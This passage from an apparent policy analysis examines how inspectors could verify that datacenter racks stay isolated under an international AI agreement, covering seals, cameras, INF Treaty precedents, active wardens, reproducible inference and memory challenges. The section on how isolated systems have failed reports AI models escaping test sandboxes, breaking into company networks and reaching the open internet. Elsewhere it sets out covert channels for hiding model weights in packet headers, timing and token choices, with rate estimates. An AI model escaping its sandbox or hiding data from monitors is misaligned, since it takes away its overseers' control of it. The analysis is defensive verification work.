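This suits a site with many legitimate repairs, because inspectors can compare the time on each display with the repair log. That would be a lot of work, since at one seal per repair the site would use about 18,000 seals a year. The IAEA verified 26,000 at all the world's nuclear facilities in 2023. The Time Trap also depends on the prover being unable to extract a secret from its microprocessor, and the prover may have months of unsupervised access to it. Johnston himself expects that it will always be possible to defeat any seal.

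### Cameras, enclosures and guards

Cameras cover part of the time between inspections. Tampering with a seal for four minutes is much riskier in front of a camera, which also shows who did it. The IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras in 2023. But cameras have blind spots, and someone has to look at the pictures. Johnston and colleagues also consider much surveillance hardware highly vulnerable to spoofing, in which the inspector receives false pictures or readings. The verifier therefore has to protect the camera and its cable as carefully as it protects the racks.

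An alarm that reports only trouble has a similar weakness, because somebody who blocks the signal also blocks the warning. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a sensor send a few bits a minute for as long as everything is fine, in a pattern that only the inspectors can predict. If the pattern stops, they go and look. The prover may object that it can't distinguish the pattern from stolen data. At three bits a minute, one sensor sends about 200 kilobytes a year, which is tiny compared with a model but enough for a few trade secrets. The inspectors could answer this objection by later revealing the code that generated each month's pattern, so that the prover can check that the signal contained nothing else.

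Tamper-evident enclosures protect more than a seal on a door does, because the whole surface of the box detects drilling or cutting. But Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of suitable server enclosures as an open research problem. A box that destroys its contents when it detects an intrusion would also be poorly suited to hardware that needs a repair every week.

Guards can notice things that no sensor was built to detect, but they can be bribed, threatened or bored. Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA in 2005 for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors. They think treating staff well is probably the best protection against disloyalty. The obvious arrangement for a datacenter seems to be mixed teams, in which the prover's and the verifier's guards watch each other. Outsiders would still need to test these teams, for example by hiding a harmless dummy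 device and seeing whether anyone finds it. Johnston regards a vulnerability assessment that finds no weaknesses as worthless, since every security system has them.

Surprise inspections give the prover less time to prepare, but visas, flights and a slow escort at the gate can easily give it a day's warning. A cable can be unplugged in seconds, so surprise visits are most useful against changes that take days to undo, such as implants in hundreds of trays. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection the most straightforward verification method, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an AI auditing framework whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

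### Inspectors at the factory gate

Inspectors who live at the site avoid the warning problem. The best precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories around the clock for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The inspectors watched the gates and patrolled the fence but couldn't enter the plant.

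The American inspectors went to a plant in Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had very similar first stages and travelled in similar railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans therefore brought an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the second stage inside the missile's closed canister. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

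CargoScan did not come into use until the treaty had been in force for 22 months. The Soviets had to approve its technical documents, construct its building and then approve the equipment and procedures. By January 1990 the Americans considered it ready, but Federation of American Scientists material on the dispute says that Soviet officials raised concerns about tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. In March, three missile railcars left without a scan. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the system was working under modified procedures.

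In the meantime, the inspectors measured the railcars by hand and photographed the disputed one, and the Soviets opened its canister when asked. A datacenter agreement needs similar fallbacks, since the parties may well have the same kind of argument about its radio sensors and jammers for a year or two. Until those devices work, the parties could limit the site to jobs for which simpler checks are enough.

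*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes START-style portals for datacenters. These would work well for racks, which are large, heavy and countable, but much less well for data. Soviet inspectors at the American plant in Magna, Utah, could ignore any vehicle whose cargo was smaller than the agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A 1 TB memory card is about as big as a fingernail, so guards at a datacenter could not rule out any item for being too small.

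Copying a model is harder to detect than stealing uranium, because the original stays intact. Inspectors can discover missing uranium by weighing what remains, and they have more time to do so. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. That is useful because turning the metal into a weapon also takes time, but a stolen or smuggled model is ready to run as soon as it reaches another site.

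This makes interruptions in monitoring especially damaging. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA's inspection work in Iran stopped completely. The two sides did not agree on practical steps for implementing safeguards until September, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general. Inspectors who return to a nuclear facility can at least try to account for the material. In a datacenter, they can check the cables and X-ray the trays, but they cannot establish from the racks alone that nobody copied a model while they were away.

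*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Whether a model is dangerous is indeed disputed. Isolation is closer to nuclear verification than most AI questions are, in that both sides can measure the attenuation of a steel wall with their own instruments.

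### Protecting the prover's secrets

Like radio sensors, inspectors and cameras can reveal the prover's secrets. Inspectors who spend years among the racks will learn how the operator arranges its hardware, and cameras can record screens and circuit boards. Fears of exposing secrets have blocked inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

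Negotiators usually address this through managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment, choose the route and limit what inspectors record, but it must offer other evidence that it is complying. The limits on INF inspectors were quite strict. An American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people living in a compound of about 2.5 acres, which they could leave only under escort and after asking a full day ahead.

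Managed access lets the operator cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, but a cover that hides a secret circuit board can also hide a cable. Inspectors could instead be allowed to look into every rack without bringing phones, cameras or notebooks. They could still spot an extra fibre, but they would remember little of the circuit layout. Equipment that has been near the racks should stay on site permanently, since its memory could contain anything.

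The instruments can also collect less information. CargoScan, for example, measured the length and diameter of one missile stage without having to reveal the rest of the missile. A camera at a datacenter could cover only the door of each enclosure and the floor in front of it. The recordings could stay in a safe with two locks, one for each party. The inspectors would view only the hours in which a seal or sensor registered an event, plus a few hours chosen at random.

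Each side also has to trust the equipment. Besides letting the prover take some sensors apart, the parties could copy a safeguard that Cankaya and colleagues propose for their taps. In their design, a passive splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, and the prover recomputes the result to check that it contains nothing extra. This is harder for sensors because no two receivers pick up exactly the same noise. A second sensor held by the prover could be expected to agree with the first only if the output were coarse, perhaps a single yes or no per hour.

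### Fault or cheating?

Datacenters produce many anomalies even when nobody is cheating. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is about 90 times the number of interruptions per GPU-hour in Meta's training run, presumably because ByteDance's count includes many smaller errors.

Suppose that one repair in 200 leaves behind something unexplained, such as a wrong serial number, an unlabelled cable or a broken seal. At 50 repairs a day, inspectors would see about 90 such cases a year at an honest site. If a cheating prover causes one more, each case still has about a 99 percent chance of being innocent. The verifier will wreck the agreement if it treats every case as a violation, but it will miss the real violation if it accepts every excuse.

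Counting cases can help detect a prover who cheats often. If the parties have established that 90 cases a year is normal, chance alone will rarely produce more than about 118. To detect a single act of cheating, inspectors have to examine the suspicious object itself, and the parties should agree beforehand on what happens in the first hours after it is found. At Votkinsk, the disputed railcar stood in a special building under constant American observation for more than a week while the two governments argued. At a datacenter, the parties would similarly switch off the rack, leave the suspicious part in place, keep guards from both sides beside it and preserve the traffic records for that period.

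A joint team could then look for features that an accident can't explain. A spare cable that leads nowhere was probably just left behind, but a cable that runs to an undeclared room and carries light is hard to explain as an accident. A part that broke by accident should show the same kind of damage as other broken parts of its type. If the team still can't decide, the verifier could demand inspections of similar racks or a replay of the work that the prover claims the rack did. The prover should have to accept these steps automatically, or the two sides will have to negotiate each one.

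Procedures like these work only if both governments want them to. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reviews disputes under three arms-control treaties, including INF and START. It finds that success often depended more on politics than on technology, and chiefly on how committed the parties were to arms control. The CargoScan dispute fits this conclusion well, since the experts settled it in five days at a time when both governments wanted the treaty to succeed.

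### How isolated systems have failed

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at the Iranian plant in Natanz, although the plant's control network had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, and people carried drives and laptops in and out of such plants for work. The plant's defenders had relied on the lack of a connection and paid too little attention to what people brought in. Stuxnet also played back recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking. A verifier's cameras could be spoofed in the same way.

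Hand-carried drives are the usual route across an air gap. The security company ESET reviewed 17 known sets of malware for air-gapped networks in 2021 and found that all of them used USB drives and none used radio or sound. The review can't prove that radio or sound attacks never happen, because it covers only malware that somebody caught, and a file on a drive is easier to find afterwards than a radio signal. But it does suggest that a verifier with a limited budget should spend more of it on searching people and shredding drives than on preventing radio and sound leaks.

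Two cases from 2026 concern AI companies that believed their test environments were cut off from the internet. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research network. They also reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. The isolation depended on that shared software having no serious flaws, and nobody had found these flaws before the models did.

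On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had no reason to hide anything and still misjudged the anomaly, so a verifier should not leave such decisions to whoever is on shift.

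Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which the model had reached the open internet. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the company said a "configuration error" had left the connection open. Anthropic says that it began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The logs already contained evidence of the incidents, but nobody had checked them for internet access until the OpenAI case. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

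Both cases involved software sandboxes, not physical isolation. In a software sandbox, the computers have a working connection to a larger network, and programs decide what may pass through it. A bug or a wrong setting can open the sandbox instantly and from anywhere, but it cannot connect two unplugged cables. The incidents are therefore no evidence that models could escape from a properly isolated rack.

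Attempts by the AI models to get out matter for racks that keep a tapped uplink or a management connection, because software still controls what passes through those. An anomaly could come from a fault, a cheating prover, or a model looking for a way out on its own. To find open connections before a model does, inspectors can run a program on the racks at irregular intervals. The program tries to contact an outside computer, and the inspectors check whether anything arrives.

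## What could isolation miss, and what other checks help?

Even if the racks can communicate only through the tapped uplink, the prover could still hide messages in the traffic that the agreement permits. It could also run a secret computation that fits inside one rack and so doesn't need the links that the inspectors have cut. Neither violates the isolation assumption, so better shielding and more cable tracing won't prevent them.

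### Hidden messages in headers and timing

Every packet of data on a network starts with headers, which contain the addresses and numbers that computers use to deliver it. The sender can choose some of these numbers freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection can pick any port number in a wide range. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a server choosing among 28,232 ports can hide about 15 bits in each connection it opens. The server can hide more data in the number at which a connection starts counting its data and in the padding of short packets. The verifier's hashes don't reveal this, because they cover only the contents of the packets.

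An active warden removes this freedom by rewriting the headers of packets passing through it. It sets the padding to zeros and replaces the port and sequence numbers with random ones. Replies carry the replacement numbers, so the warden restores the originals from a table that takes about 200 bytes per connection. Numbers chosen by a simple counting rule would be easier to check than random ones, but outside hackers who can predict sequence numbers may be able to hijack a connection.

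The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the warden collects packets in a buffer and sends them on a fixed schedule. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds. The prover can convey log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits per 10-millisecond window, or 1.9 kbit/s, by varying how many packets it sends in each window.

The order of the packets is a bigger problem, because the prover controls all the connections at once. If 1,000 connections each send one packet per window, the packets can leave in 1,000! orders. The choice of order can convey about 8,500 bits per window, or 850 kbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an agreed order. The prover could then signal through timing only by opening and closing connections.

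### How two rivals can share a warden

Earlier wardens had a single owner who trusted the device. In a verification agreement, whoever controlled the warden's random numbers could use them to send messages. The prover could fill the port numbers with pieces of a model, for example. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the two parties generate the numbers together:

1. The prover and the verifier each pick a random number, using their own equipment.
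2. Each sends the other a commitment, such as a hash, that fixes the number without revealing it.
3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

The result is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random. The party that reveals last could still refuse to reveal its number whenever it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat refusals as suspicious. The parties can prepare long lists of numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets. The warden has to use the numbers in order, since it could otherwise send a message by choosing which number to use next.

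Optical splitters let both parties check that the warden follows the list. Each party receives its own copy of the warden's output and compares the numbers in it with the list. An isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the watching party from interfering with the signal.

The link that carries hashes to the verifier works similarly. A chip trusted by the verifier calculates the hashes. The prover's equipment then re-times them so that the chip can't hide a message in their timing, and a splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover hasn't changed them. Neither party has to trust the other's chips, but both have to trust the splitters and isolators. These contain no electronics and are simple enough for each side to take some apart to examine.

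Nobody has yet tested the complete design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, and other researchers have built wardens for a single owner that handle 100 Gbit/s. If data is still encrypted when it reaches the warden, a prover who chooses the keys can hide messages in them, so the parties might have to generate the keys jointly too.

### Hidden messages in model outputs

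A warden can replace a port number because its exact value doesn't matter, but it can't freely change the words of an answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. A cheating prover could instead pick tokens that encode a secret message, and the answer would still read normally.

The verifier can limit this by requiring the prover to use a known seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. Repeating the computation with the same prompt, model and seed should produce the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't. Because computers round their results, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and an accelerator may group its additions differently depending on how many requests it handles at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change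 which one the model picks. A check that allows for these differences will also miss some deliberate changes.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining leak from the results of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In that work, a check that rarely raised false alarms left the cheater less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. The tested model had a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the maximum is log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits per token, and 0.5 percent of that is about 0.1 bits. For a site with 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

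200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 Mbit/s.

At that rate, the prover could send a 1 TB model out of the site in a little over two days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is generating text and the prover manipulates every answer. But manipulating 1 percent of the answers would still give 400 kbit/s, 40 times the 10 kbit/s limit that would rule out most bulk cheating.

The estimate also casts doubt on Cankaya's earlier guess that only about 100 bit/s would get through a well-defended uplink. For the site in that guess, which generates 10⁸ tokens per second, this works out to a millionth of a bit per token, 100,000 times less than the 0.1 bits that the tolerant check leaves. The guess can be right only if the verifier can repeat the computations almost exactly.

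### Making inference reproducible

Exact repetition looks increasingly practical. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and others showing that inference can already give identical results, down to the last bit, if the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests an accelerator processes together) stay the same. They also report that DeepSeek has released software for its V4 model whose results don't depend on the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed.

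The prover would have to log how it grouped requests, which software versions it ran, how it divided the work among accelerators and which seeds it used. The verifier could then repeat the computation on identical hardware, or imitate that hardware's rounding in software, so it would no longer mistake an altered token for a rounding difference.

The verifier would still check only a sample of the answers, so the prover could fill a few of them entirely with hidden data and hope that the verifier doesn't pick them. At 17 bits per token, a 1 TB model takes up about 470 billion tokens, or 0.004 percent of what the site generates in a year. If the verifier repeats 3,200 randomly chosen answers every day for a year, it is practically certain to pick at least one that contains hidden data. The chance falls to 93 percent if the prover first compresses the model 16-fold, and to 35 percent with 100-fold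 compression. The verifier might therefore want to check more than 3,200 answers a day, but exact repetition would already make hiding data in the answers much riskier for the prover.

If exact repetition proves too difficult, the warden could help choose the tokens. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the racks send it the probabilities of about 50 candidates for each token. The warden would add just enough noise to hide the rounding differences, pick a token and send back its number. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. However, every token would depend on one more device, which the operator might dislike, and somebody would have to test whether the noise makes the answers worse.

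### Faked failures and physical leaks

The prover can also send information by breaking off an answer and blaming a fault. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the stopping point can carry log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits. With 96 hardware failures a day, this gives about 1 kbit per day. The rate could be higher, because software errors also interrupt answers. If interruptions were 90 times as common, as explicit failures were in ByteDance's logs, the channel would carry about 1.3 bit/s. Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious failure rates, or having the warden break off some answers at random.

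The table compares these estimates with two published leaks from ordinary PCs.

| Route | Rate | Time to send a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, with a tolerant check | 40 Mbit/s for the site | 2.3 days |
| Order of packets from 1,000 connections, before the warden fixes it | 850 kbit/s | 109 days |
| Radio from one PC's memory, through a concrete wall | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |
| One PC's own power line | 1 kbit/s | 250 years |
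| Faked hardware failures | 1 kbit per day for the site | 22 million years |

Many racks could leak at once, so a fair comparison adds up their leaks. If every eight-rack pod leaked 5 kbit/s, roughly MIRI's target, a site with 200,000 accelerators would leak about 1.7 Mbit/s. That is still less than a twentieth of the worst-case rate for model outputs.

Until inference is reproducible, spending heavily on the last few decibels of shielding or on better power filters makes little sense, because a prover could send out a model by hiding it in the answers. Cables, fast hidden radios and pocket-sized drives still deserve attention first, because each can move data much faster than 40 Mbit/s. Once the verifier can repeat inference exactly, radio and power-line leaks will again be among the fastest remaining routes. Faked failures matter only for very short messages, but two would be enough to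 identify the best of a million designs.

### When one rack is enough

Cutting the links between racks prevents large training runs only if those runs need more than one rack. As manufacturers connect more accelerators inside each rack, a single rack can handle larger runs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which the research firm SemiAnalysis describes as the successor to NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks, still has 72 accelerators. But according to figures that Cankaya collected, it has about 21 TB of fast memory, compared with 13.5 TB in the first Grace Blackwell version. The planned NVL576, from the Rubin Ultra generation, would have about 150 TB. In April 2026 Cankaya described it as "on the horizon".

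Cankaya claimed that one NVL576 could train what then counted as a frontier model, and it probably has enough memory to do so. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 10.7 TB for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. A current GB300 rack already has 20.7 TB, which would leave room for intermediate results.

Time is a much bigger problem. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 took about 885,000 GPU-days on H100 accelerators. If each accelerator in the new rack does the work of *s* H100s, a rack with 576 of them needs

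885,000 / (576 × *s*) ≈ 1,540/*s* days.

If *s* is between 4 and 10, a range that is assumed rather than measured, the run would take between five months and a little over a year. One NVL576 could therefore plausibly reproduce a leading model from 2024. A rack with 72 accelerators of the same speed would need eight times as long.

Llama 3 no longer represents the frontier, though. If a current training run takes the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for 100 days, the same rack would need five to twelve years. Cankaya's claim therefore looks too strong for a model trained from scratch with today's largest budgets. It could still become true for a somewhat weaker model, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

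A prover could also take a permitted model already in the rack and train it further for a forbidden purpose, such as weapons research. This might take only a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, so it could also look much like ordinary service to customers. Even today's 72-accelerator racks may be large enough for these uses.

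The effect of isolation also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The number in a name like NVL576 refers to the accelerators that NVLink connects, which NVIDIA could spread over several cabinets. Isolating each cabinet would then cut the NVLink connections between them, but a boundary around the whole system would leave all 576 accelerators connected. An agreement should therefore limit the number of connected accelerators rather than the number of racks.

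### Taps and limits on the internal links

Four technical checks could help expose secret work inside the datacenter. They depend on isolation to very different degrees.

| Check | What it could reveal or prevent | Dependence on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on east-west links | Undeclared training across pods, loading of undeclared models | High |
| Bandwidth limits | Large training runs across several racks | Very high |
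| Timed memory challenges | Secret models or results in storage | Low for main memory, high for drives |
| Accounting for computing capacity | Accelerators busy with undeclared work | Fairly low |

The links between pods carry far too much data to store, so Cankaya proposes checking random samples. A splitter on each fibre diverts a little light, and an optical switch connects one of 256 fibres at a time to a processor, which hashes part of what it receives. A sample might contain a piece of a gradient. Since the gradient's values are practically unique to one computation, the verifier can repeat a small part of the declared training run and see whether they match.

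Cankaya estimates that sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic between pods would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 percent of the pod's $12 million share of the datacenter. Tapping the compute fabric at lower levels could cost up to 1.5 percent. For the storage fabric, he estimates 0.3 to 0.5 percent, but 0.6 to 0.75 percent in an appendix. The parts he lists add up to the lower range, and replacing incompatible optical modules would account for most of the difference.

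Supply may be a bigger problem than cost. Cankaya calculates that tapping the compute fabric for all the world's AI accelerators would take about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make a little over 50,000 a year by 2029. The parties would have to start with the largest sites or find another way to take samples.

These taps are least able to detect computation within a single rack, because simple splitters can't read the copper links between its accelerators. Cankaya thinks a copper tap would require help from the company that makes the switches or the retimers, the chips that refresh a signal along a cable. It would be at least a year before manufacturing could begin. A tap on the storage fabric could still detect a rack loading a secret model from shared storage, but it would miss the use of a model already on the rack's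 own drives.

A hidden cable between two pods would bypass all of these taps, so the taps need the same cable inspections as the uplink. They still have some value if isolation is imperfect. For example, a prover who loads a secret model over the normal storage network leaves evidence there, even if the prover later sends the results out by radio.

Bandwidth limits depend on isolation even more, because a cap on one link achieves nothing if traffic can take another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits each compute tray's bandwidth with DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. Their own monitor ran on the prover's servers, but a limit enforced on a separate card is harder for the server's software to evade. The card also blocks excess traffic, so it doesn't matter if a monitor misses a short burst.

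The prover still owns the trays, so the verifier would need control over the software on each tray's network card and a way to detect if someone replaces the card. Even then, limiting the card could slow training across many racks but not within a single NVL72 rack, where NVLink connects the trays separately.

### Timed memory challenges

A secret model has to be stored somewhere, and a memory challenge can test whether there is room for it. The verifier fills the rack's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the prover has overwritten some of the data to make room for a secret model, it can't correctly answer requests for the overwritten pieces. The data must be truly random, because a prover that knew a formula for generating the data could delete the data and calculate the requested pieces.

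The prover might also keep a copy of the random data on another machine and fetch pieces from there. The verifier can detect this by timing the answers. A server reads its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds even on a very fast network. The timing device has to be close to the server, or ordinary network delays would hide the difference.

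Because of this timing test, a challenge to main memory depends little on isolation. A slow radio leak wouldn't help the prover, since sending a 64-byte answer at 1 kbit/s takes half a second. Drives are harder to check because they respond much more slowly than main memory. Another server's memory could answer as fast as the rack's own drive, so the verifier has to make sure the rack has no hidden fast link.

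Challenges are difficult to run while a rack serves users, because the contents of its memory change constantly. They are more practical for wiping a rack. Overwriting a pod's main memory takes tens of minutes, and overwriting its drives takes hours. If wiping takes six hours a month, the operator loses less than 1 percent of its computing time.

Regular wipes would be a strong defence against long training runs in a single rack. A monthly wipe would erase the progress of a secret five-month run unless the prover had saved it elsewhere, which could mean moving about 10 TB for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The verifier would have to wipe connected racks at the same time, or the prover could move the data from one to another. After each wipe, the operator would reload its permitted models through the tapped uplink. Wipes wouldn't prevent jobs that finish within a month, such as modest further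 training of a permitted model.

### Accounting for computing capacity

A secret computation uses accelerators that could have done declared work. Baker and colleagues propose estimating total computing from measurements such as power draw and checking whether the declared jobs account for it. Computers that the parties have physically secured would repeat parts of those jobs to confirm that the prover described them accurately.

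Nobody knows exactly how much computing a job should need. A prover could claim that its software is inefficient, or report doing a calculation twice when it did it only once. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable efficiency and its power draw as an open research problem.

If the accounts are accurate to within 5 percent, the prover could divert 10,000 accelerators from a site with 200,000 without being detected. A single 72-accelerator rack is 0.04 percent of the site, so a site-wide total would never show that one had been diverted. The verifier therefore has to do the accounts rack by rack.

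At that level, even a 5 percent margin is useful. A prover who could secretly use only 5 percent of an NVL576 would need 20 times as long for the Llama 3 run, or at least eight years. But 5 percent is still about 29 accelerators, which could test many weapon designs over several months. Accounting is much better at preventing secret training of large models than at preventing small secret jobs with short answers.

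Power measurements don't require the racks to be free of hidden data links, although the verifier does need to know about every power cable. Isolation still matters because a secret link could carry finished answers into a rack from an undeclared site. The operator could then pass them off as the rack's work while its accelerators did something else. For a rack with 72 accelerators generating 2,000 tokens per second each, the link would need to carry about 2.3 Mbit/s. That is slow for a cable but much faster than any published leak from ordinary hardware. Secret receivers would therefore be a real problem for the accounts, though they otherwise matter little.

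Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews don't depend on the racks being isolated, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Secretly training a model across hundreds of racks would probably involve many engineers, while a job on one rack might need only two or three.
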